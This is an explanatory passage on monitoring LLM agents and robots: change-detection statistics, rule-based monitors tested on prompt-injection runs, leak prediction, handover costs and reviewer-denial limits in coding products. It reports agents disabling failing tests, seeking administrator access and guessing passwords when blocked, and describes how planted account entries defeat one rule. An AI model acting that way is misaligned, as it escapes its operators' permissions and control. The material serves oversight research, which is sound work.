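Rules about company policy can have much higher false-alarm rates than the 5% in this example. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information to someone. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of the 123 normal runs (29.3%).

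An alarm was only about 2.4 times as likely in a successful attack as in a normal run. If 1% of runs contained a successful attack, about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this imprecise are suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions automatically.

The main cause was missing information in the logs. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rules flagged every payment whether or not the user wanted it. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, so the same rules could separate approved changes from unapproved ones.

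More specific rules also reduce false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about payments with one that flags a payment only if its recipient never appeared in the account data the agent had looked up. In banking tasks, this lowered the share of flagged normal runs from 44% to 24%, while the share of flagged attacks fell only from 79% to 70%. But an attacker could defeat the new rule in 94% of the runs it flagged by planting one line that looked like an entry in the account data. The researchers prevented this by trusting a recipient only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made.

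Many of the correct alarms left little time to act. The general rules flagged 52.4% of successful attacks before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call, which is early enough for a program to block the call but too late for a person who reads the log afterward.

### Errors that come in clusters

CUSUM's guarantee assumes that one violation doesn't make the next more likely, but agents often repeat their mistakes. If invalid calls in the failed coding runs had been independent, about 92% of runs with 30 actions would have contained at least one. Only 46.6% of failed runs did, and those runs averaged 5.3 invalid calls. Differences in project and run length explain part of this pattern, and repeated mistakes probably explain much of the rest.

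When violations cluster, false alarms can be far more frequent than the threshold was meant to allow. In the chess example, two illegal moves in a row trigger the alarm, and false alarms were guaranteed to be at least 1,000 moves apart on average. Suppose the model still makes illegal moves 2.2% of the time in normal positions, but half of its illegal moves are followed by another because it gets a second try and repeats the error. False alarms would then occur about every 180 moves.

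One remedy, as with a robot's overrides, is to count episodes instead of single violations. Shan and colleagues define an episode as the stretch from the first invalid call until the agent carries out the command it intended. By this definition, about 30% of the episodes never ended, because the agent did not retry the command. An overseer's program therefore needs a cutoff for ending an episode, such as five legal actions in a row. It also needs a new value of $p_0$, the rate at which episodes begin in normal operation.

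Counting episodes ignores repetition, which can itself be a warning. An agent that sends the same badly formed call 12 times produces one episode, and so does an agent that corrects its mistake at once. The overseer could also record the length of each episode and set a limit on it.

The scores can also account for the dependence by using one pair of rates after a legal action and another after a violation. If half of violations are normally followed by another, a repeat is weak evidence of a shift and adds little to the sum. Saha and Ramdas (2026) developed detectors that cover this kind of dependence and don't require the rates in advance, in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*.

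### When the normal rate changes

A detector can also fail because the agent's work changes. Any pair of rates has a break-even point, the true violation rate at which the sum neither rises nor falls on average:

$$r^* = \frac{\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}.$$

With a normal violation rate of $p_0 = 2\%$ and an unfamiliar-situation rate of $p_1 = 20\%$, the sum rises on average when the agent breaks rules in more than about 8% of its actions. Suppose an overseer sets these rates for travel bookings and the agent moves on to banking tasks, where it normally breaks rules 10% of the time. The sum would then rise on average, and with an alarm threshold of $h = \ln 1000$, it would cause a false alarm after about 145 actions.

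The rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 11.1% of normal travel runs but 79.2% of normal banking runs. Scores from different kinds of task can still be added together if each kind has its own $p_0$, because each score then has a negative average as long as that task's rate is normal.

A separate baseline for each task leaves less data to estimate each one. If an agent made no violations in 100 normal actions on one task, the estimate of $p_0$ is zero and the score $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ is infinite, so a single violation would trigger the alarm. It is safer to set $p_0$ to the highest plausible rate, which after $n$ actions without a violation is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 actions.

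The baseline is also specific to a model. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by the small model Qwen2.5-7B, then used it on Llama-3.1-8B with matching tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of successful runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

Changing the harness can shift the baseline too. Gurram's agents at first saw the names of their tools but not the required arguments, so they made many malformed calls. After the arguments were added to the prompt, these calls largely disappeared, and the rule about a second error stopped only 2.7% of runs. A baseline from before that change would have been much too high afterward, which would have made the detector slow to react to a new problem.

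*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of drift, including user feedback, the document retrieval system and the policy for refusing requests. An overseer should collect a new baseline after any deliberate change of this kind.

Dubey also wrote checks that need no baseline, which recompute an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. Such checks catch only errors somebody anticipated. Dubey's caught 60% of failures in one set of runs and 54% in a later one, with no false alarms in 127 correct runs. By the same $3/n$ rule, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%.

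### Detecting a shift of unknown size

An overseer can measure $p_0$ in normal operation but usually has to guess $p_1$. A guess that is too high can make the detector miss small shifts. The chess detector with $p_1 = 72\%$ has a break-even point of 26%, so its sum falls on average in near-familiar positions, where 17% of Claude's moves are illegal. It would still raise an alarm after about 36 moves, because two illegal moves in a row are enough. A higher threshold would require a longer and much less likely series of illegal moves.

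Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that doesn't require a known $p_1$. Detectors of this kind can be understood as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who bets before every action that it will be a violation, at odds that are fair if the violation rate is $p_0$. The gambler's wealth changes as follows:

$$M_t = \max(1, M_{t-1}) \cdot \bigl(1 + \lambda (x_t - p_0)\bigr), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

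Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and $1/p_0$, and the gambler starts again with 1 whenever the wealth falls below 1. In normal operation, the bets do not make money on average, so if the wealth reaches 1,000, the violation rate has probably risen. If the alarm is set to go off at 1,000, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 actions apart, whatever the size of the bet.

CUSUM is a special case. With the bet size

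$$\lambda = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)},$$

a violation multiplies the wealth by $p_1/p_0$ and a legal action multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$. These are CUSUM's likelihood ratios, and the logarithm of the wealth follows the same path as CUSUM's sum whenever it is above zero.

The overseer can therefore try several values of $p_1$ at once by running one detector for each and raising an alarm when their average wealth reaches 1,000. The guarantee against false alarms still holds for the average. With three detectors, the alarm comes at the latest when one of them reaches 3,000, so not knowing $p_1$ raises the best detector's threshold by at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in log wealth. If the true rate matches one of the guesses, this adds about half a move to the delay in random chess positions and about 5 moves in near-familiar ones.

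The guarantee holds even if actions aren't independent, as long as the chance of a violation in normal operation never exceeds $p_0$, whatever has just happened. An agent that repeats half of its illegal moves breaks this condition, so the overseer would still have to count episodes or use separate rates after a violation.

Other methods also don't need a known $p_0$. The detectors of Saha and Ramdas are designed to detect any change from one unknown rate to another, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), an overview, describes a related approach for changes from any average to any other. These methods need a period of normal operation before the change for comparison. If an agent starts a run in an unfamiliar situation and its violation rate is high from the first action, they have no change to detect. An overseer can detect that case only with a baseline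 from earlier runs.

### Predicting a breach from legal steps

A monitor can also estimate where a series of legal actions is leading. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied data leaks in which every step looks harmless. An agent might read customer emails, save a summary and then send it to someone outside the company. Their monitor assigns the run to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone.

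The monitor treats these levels as a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next level depends only on the current one. From 285 training runs, mostly of Claude Sonnet, the researchers estimated a table $P$ of the chances of moving between levels in one step. A run at the mild level, for instance, had a 13% chance of becoming a violation at the next step. Multiplying the table by itself gives the chances over several steps:

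$$\Pr(\text{violation within } k \text{ steps} \mid \text{level } i) = \bigl[P^k\bigr]_{i,\,\text{violated}}.$$

For the mild level, the chance within five steps was 46% overall, but 85% in research and communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each kind of task and raises an alarm when the predicted chance passes a threshold.

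In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

Much of the monitor's success may come from knowing the kind of task. In the full set of 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent took any action would have caught 97% of the runs with violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe runs. To show how much the agent's actions add, the monitor would have to be tested on a single kind of task in which some runs have violations and others don't.

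Violations were also very common in the test, occurring in 38 of the 72 runs. About 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but if only 1% of runs contained a violation, about 7% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. Some of the recorded violations may not have been real leaks, since the monitor assumed that an email sent after the agent read sensitive data contained that data.

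A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters. A model that also used the previous level predicted the next level correctly 82% of the time, compared with 75% for the model that used only the current level. But the monitor built on the larger model caught the same share of violations, with the same share of false alarms, as the one built on the smaller model.

This monitor and a violation count suit different problems. The Markov model can warn of a leak made up entirely of permitted calls, but it would not detect an agent that keeps calling a tool that no longer exists.

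With enough labeled runs, a developer can train a model to predict failure directly. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read an unfinished run and estimate the chance that it will fail. The model scored above 90% on a weighted measure of accuracy on two collections of runs, including the one on which Dubey's monitor caught 4.8% of failures. The two figures measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues also had the advantage of a training set of failed runs, which Dubey deliberately did without. An overseer has no failed runs to train on for a situation that an agent has never met, but CUSUM needs only the rules and a baseline from normal work.

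## Handing control back to a person

An overseer can respond to an alarm in several ways. From the least to the most disruptive, they are:

- *Return the error.* The harness tells the agent what was wrong with its action and lets it try again.
- *Ask a question.* The agent keeps control but requests one fact or one permission, as when the Waymo car asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals.
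- *Pause.* The agent stops acting until a person decides whether it may continue.
- *Move to a safe state.* The agent or its harness brings the task to a point where it can wait without harm. A pause alone may not achieve this, for example if a robot stops while holding a pan over a flame.
- *Transfer control.* A person takes over the task. This is a *handover* in the full sense.

### When a handover is worth its cost

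Let $p$ be the chance that the task will fail, given the alarm, and $L$ the loss if it does. Let $r$ be the share of that loss that a person can still prevent, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. Without a handover, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is $p(1-r)L + c$. A handover is therefore worthwhile when

$$p \times r \times L > c.$$

The table applies this rule to two actions, with invented dollar amounts. The 15% is the share of alarms that were correct in the earlier example, where shifts were rare.

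| | Editing a file on the agent's own branch | Deleting a customer database that has no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, $p$ | 15% | 15% |
| Preventable share, $r$ | 80% | 90% |
| Loss, $L$ | $60 | $50,000 |
| Expected saving, $prL$ | $7.20 | $6,750 |
| Cost of interrupting, $c$ | $20 | $20 |
| Better response | Return the error | Hand over before the deletion |
| Lowest $p$ that justifies a handover | 42% | 0.04% |

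An engineer needs half an hour to undo a bad edit, so an interruption is worthwhile only if at least 42% of alarms are correct. For the database deletion, almost any alarm justifies an interruption if it comes in time. Once the database is gone, $r$ is zero and a handover can't prevent the loss.

Operators can list many irreversible actions in advance. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, lists actions that an automatic reviewer blocks by default, including mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, and force pushes, which can overwrite a software project's shared history. An overseer could use a lower alarm threshold for tasks that involve such actions than for other tasks.

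### Letting the agent try again

An agent can often fix a malformed action without a person's help if it is shown the error. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks whether each action fits the required format. If it doesn't, the agent receives the faulty action, the relevant history and the format, and must output only a corrected action. The environment accepted the new action in 92.6% of these cases, though that doesn't necessarily mean the action was a good one.

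Sentry also checks valid actions for problems. A language model checks the last five steps for repetition, stalled work and reasoning that the observations don't support. When it finds a problem, it advises the agent, using up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. It later reads up to ten further steps to judge whether the agent has recovered, and stores a new lesson only if the agent has. By this measure, agents recovered from 64% of the progress failures and 70% of the reasoning failures.

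Some of those agents would have recovered anyway. To measure the effect of the advice, Ji and colleagues ran two copies of the agent from its state at each of 200 interventions, one with advice and one without. With advice, 60.5% of the copies recovered, compared with 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in 101.

The same kind of experiment can supply the numbers for the decision rule. If failure means not recovering, $p$ was 66.5% for the copies without advice. The advice reduced the failure rate by 27 percentage points, which is $p \times r$, so $r$ was about 0.41. An overseer could estimate $p \times r$ for handovers the same way, by randomly skipping some of them on low-stakes tasks and comparing the failure rates.

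Unnecessary advice can make an agent perform worse. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent based on a small open model scored 0.170 on average without help and 0.468 with Sentry. When Sentry gave advice without first checking whether the agent needed it, the score fell to 0.136, lower than with no help.

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a similar system in everyday use at Meta. They found tool-call failures, loops, ignored instructions or unrequested changes in about 29% of some 43,000 coding runs. Tool-call failures alone affected 14%. Wink works as follows:

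1. At fixed intervals, a language model reads the run so far and looks for these problems. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. If the model finds one, it writes a correction, such as the right arguments for a tool.
3. The harness inserts the correction into the agent's conversation, where the developer does not see it.

The agent recovered in 91% of the runs with one intervention and 79% of those with several, as scored by another language model. These figures have no comparison group. In a 15-day test, Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for half of the live traffic. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, and engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often. These effects are much smaller than the recovery rates suggest. The live test included many sessions in which nothing went wrong, and agents often recover without help, as a third of the unaided copies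 did in the Sentry experiment.

Corrections of this kind may also help on some tasks and hurt on others. When Ji and colleagues tested Wink with their small model, Wink raised the WebShop score from 0.170 to 0.264 but lowered the share of steps completed on a set of recorded web tasks from 42% to 37%.

### Agents that stop too late or too early

A correction can't help if the agent lacks something that only a person can provide, such as permission to change a folder. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 102 bug-fixing tasks that agents could normally attempt without help. They added obstacles such as a read-only folder or a missing software package, and gave eight models up to 80 steps per run.

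For each obstacle, the researchers defined when an agent had seen enough to know that it needed help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached this point at step 5. By then, the system had rejected its edit, the folder belonged to the administrator, and an attempt to change the permissions had failed. The agent kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

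The researchers then repeated the runs, but gave the agent an extra tool, `escalate_to_human`, and instructions for using it. The tool ends the run and files a report for a person. The table covers obstacles the agent could not remove.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
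| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. The agent took 7.5 steps on average to see sufficient evidence, and every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after that point. The failed and rejected actions therefore gave a warning before the agent tried to break more serious rules.

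The option to hand over also led some agents to give up on problems that would have resolved themselves. In one test, the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works) failed twice and then recovered. Ten runs ended in a handover without any code changes, and all ten failed the final tests. Nine of them were GPT-5.6 Terra runs. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop of 13 out of 204 runs, and early handovers explain at most nine of those 13. The overall drop was not statistically significant by the study's threshold.

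In the decision rule, $c$ should include the lost repairs as well as a person's time, because a handover can interrupt a run that would have succeeded. After one failed call, $p$ is low because the fault may well be temporary. If a retry also fails, $p$ rises. An overseer could therefore help avoid unnecessary interruptions by requiring a failed retry before a handover, except where the retry itself could do damage.

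Some agents rarely ask for help even when they can. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, used the tool for requesting help in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting obstacle. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to this model's harness. The monitor checks for telling combinations of errors, such as a rejected edit and a failed permission change on the same folder, then reminds the agent to review what it can still do and offers it a partly completed report.

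On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the obstacle and let the agent continue, and the share of blocked tasks the agent solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without an obstacle, the success rate barely changed, from 50.3% without the monitor to 49.0% with it. This is good evidence that a pattern of rejected actions can trigger useful handovers. But the script always responded immediately and fixed the problem, and a busy engineer might not do either.

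### Pause limits in coding products

The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex stop after a fixed number of rejected actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions before they run. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for permission instead. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action.

In Codex, a reviewer agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex aborts its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

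Both products count rule violations, as judged by a language model. An agent that keeps calling a tool that doesn't exist would not reach either product's limit, because no reviewer blocks those calls.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely the Codex reviewer intervenes. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed a review and the reviewer denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

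The two sets of limits have different effects in long sessions. Suppose that in normal work a reviewer denies 1% of reviewed actions, evenly spaced. Codex would never reach its limit of ten denials in 50 reviews, but Claude Code would reach its total of 20 after about 2,000 reviewed actions, even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed. If an agent went wrong and had two of every three actions denied, Codex would stop it at the 14th reviewed action and Claude Code at the 29th.

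A limit on denials also gives an agent fewer chances to get a harmful action approved. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, an agent would get at least one approval 26% of the time with three attempts and 64% of the time with ten. Real attempts are not independent, since the reviewer can see earlier ones, but a low limit is still safer than a high one.

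### How well people respond

Frequent permission requests make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's actions. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

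Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the company's usage data also suggest that people approve routine requests out of habit. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of the difference must come from the requests themselves, since most commands are harmless and people have preferences about plans.

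This decline means that each unnecessary alarm can reduce the value of later ones, because a person who overlooks the danger prevents no loss. It also changes the result of the decision rule. Suppose an alarm with $p = 0.15$ concerns a force push that could destroy $1,000 worth of work, and an interruption costs $20. If the person catches 17% of dangerous commands, the expected saving is $0.15 \times 0.17 \times 1{,}000 \approx 26$ dollars, so the interruption is worthwhile. If the person catches only 5%, the expected saving falls to $7.50, which is less than the interruption costs.

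#### Time to regain understanding

People also need time to understand a situation they have not been following. The best measurements come from automated driving. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about three seconds on average to take back control, and longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. But drivers may still drive badly after they take control. In a simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

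A software engineer who takes over a long coding run faces a similar delay. The engineer can approve the next command in a second, but may need to read dozens of earlier steps to judge whether it is sensible. An overseer who measures only how fast people respond to alarms would therefore overestimate $r$.

#### What a handover message must contain

A good message reduces the amount that the person has to read. Chen and colleagues identify four parts:

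- *The obstacle:* the action that failed, what it was meant to change, and the error message.
- *The progress:* what the agent has finished, what remains, and what it has tested.
- *The request:* the help the agent needs.
- *The condition for resuming:* something the person can check to know that work can continue.

For the read-only folder, the agent might usefully tell the person that it has written a fix and saved it elsewhere but has not tested it. It would then ask for write access to the folder, identifying it by name.

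Agents often leave part of their progress out of their reports. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of these reports and found that almost all fully described the obstacle, the request and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely. Overall, 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. GPT-5.6 Terra also wrote some of the reports and gave its own the best ratings, although it was not told which model had written them.

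Asking for help often and explaining the problem well are separate skills. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, filed a report in 82.0% of runs with a lasting obstacle, but only 52.7% of its reports were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder-30B filed one in 19.7% of runs, and 86.9% of those were sufficient. A harness could fill in some of the missing information, since it already records the changed files, the tests and the rejected actions.

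### One person for several robots

If alarms are reliable, one person can supervise several robots without watching any of them continuously. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built such a system for robot arms that had learned tasks like folding towels from human demonstrations. It responds to trouble in four steps:

1. A detector called FLOAT compares the robot's run so far with every demonstration. It matches moments in one with moments in the other and calculates how different they are. The score is the difference from the closest demonstration.
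2. If the score exceeds a threshold based on successful runs, the robot places a request for help in a queue.
3. If the robot has spilled or dropped something, it can return to an earlier pose while a person puts the objects back. The system chooses the latest moment at which the score was at most a fifth of its value at the alarm.
4. The next free operator takes over by remote control. The robots later learn from these corrections.

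FLOAT responds to unfamiliarity rather than broken rules, but a count of safety-filter overrides could feed the same queue. The researchers report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95% over four tasks. In a more detailed comparison, accuracy was 94.5% for pouring marbles into a bowl but 80.2% for hanging a mug on a holder. In the mug task, FLOAT missed 22% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful runs, for instance when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug.

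Over three rounds of work and two rounds of retraining, the success rate of ARMADA's robots rose by 25.9 percentage points on average, more than four times the gain from an earlier method that required constant supervision. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 points for the earlier method. ARMADA needed more help than the earlier method in the first round, because people also had to reset the objects.

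The number of robots that one person can supervise depends on how often they need help. If $m$ robots each request help every $T$ minutes on average, and each request takes $s$ minutes, the requests fill a share

$$\rho = \frac{m\,s}{T}$$

of the operator's time. Three robots that each need two minutes of help every ten minutes keep one person busy 60% of the time. Six would need 120%, so robots would have to stand idle while they wait. False alarms use up the same time, and a robot in real trouble may have to wait behind them. The cost of an interruption, $c$, therefore rises with the number of robots.

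### When nobody responds

An alarm also needs a default response in case no person reacts. *UN Regulation No. 157*, on automated driving, provides a detailed model. It covers cars that keep themselves in their lane and control their own speed, so that the driver can stop watching the road. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

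When the system reaches its limits, it follows a fixed sequence:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must take over. It also turns off anything unrelated to driving on its displays, such as a film.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits, and the warning becomes more insistent.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk maneuver*, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared.

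After a severe fault, the car may start this maneuver immediately. The system also checks during the trip that the driver is available, so it can react to a sleeping driver before it needs help.

These numbers determine how early the alarm has to come. A car at speed $v$ that waits for $t$ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate $a$ travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. With $t = 10$ and $a = 4$, the distance is about 200 meters at 60 km/h and 520 meters at 130 km/h. A detector that notices a problem 100 meters ahead would leave no time for an ordinary handover, so the car would have to brake at once. Ten seconds is also longer than most drivers need to take the wheel, but much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in the simulator needed to steer steadily.

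A fully driverless car may have nobody on board who can take over, so it must be able to reach a safe state by itself. The UN adopted the first global rules for such vehicles in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Coding agents often run unattended too, but their defaults differ. If Claude Code reaches its limit of blocked actions in an unattended run and can't ask for permission, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude continues with other actions. Codex aborts its turn instead. Continuing is reasonable when the remaining work is harmless, but it gives an agent that is looking for a way around the block more chances to find one.

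A software agent's equivalent of stopping at the roadside could be to save its work, give up its access to outside systems and send a handover message. Stopping at once can be unsafe, for example if the agent has moved only half the records from one database to another. The operator should therefore decide before the run which steps the agent may interrupt, which it must complete or undo, and how long it should wait for a reply.
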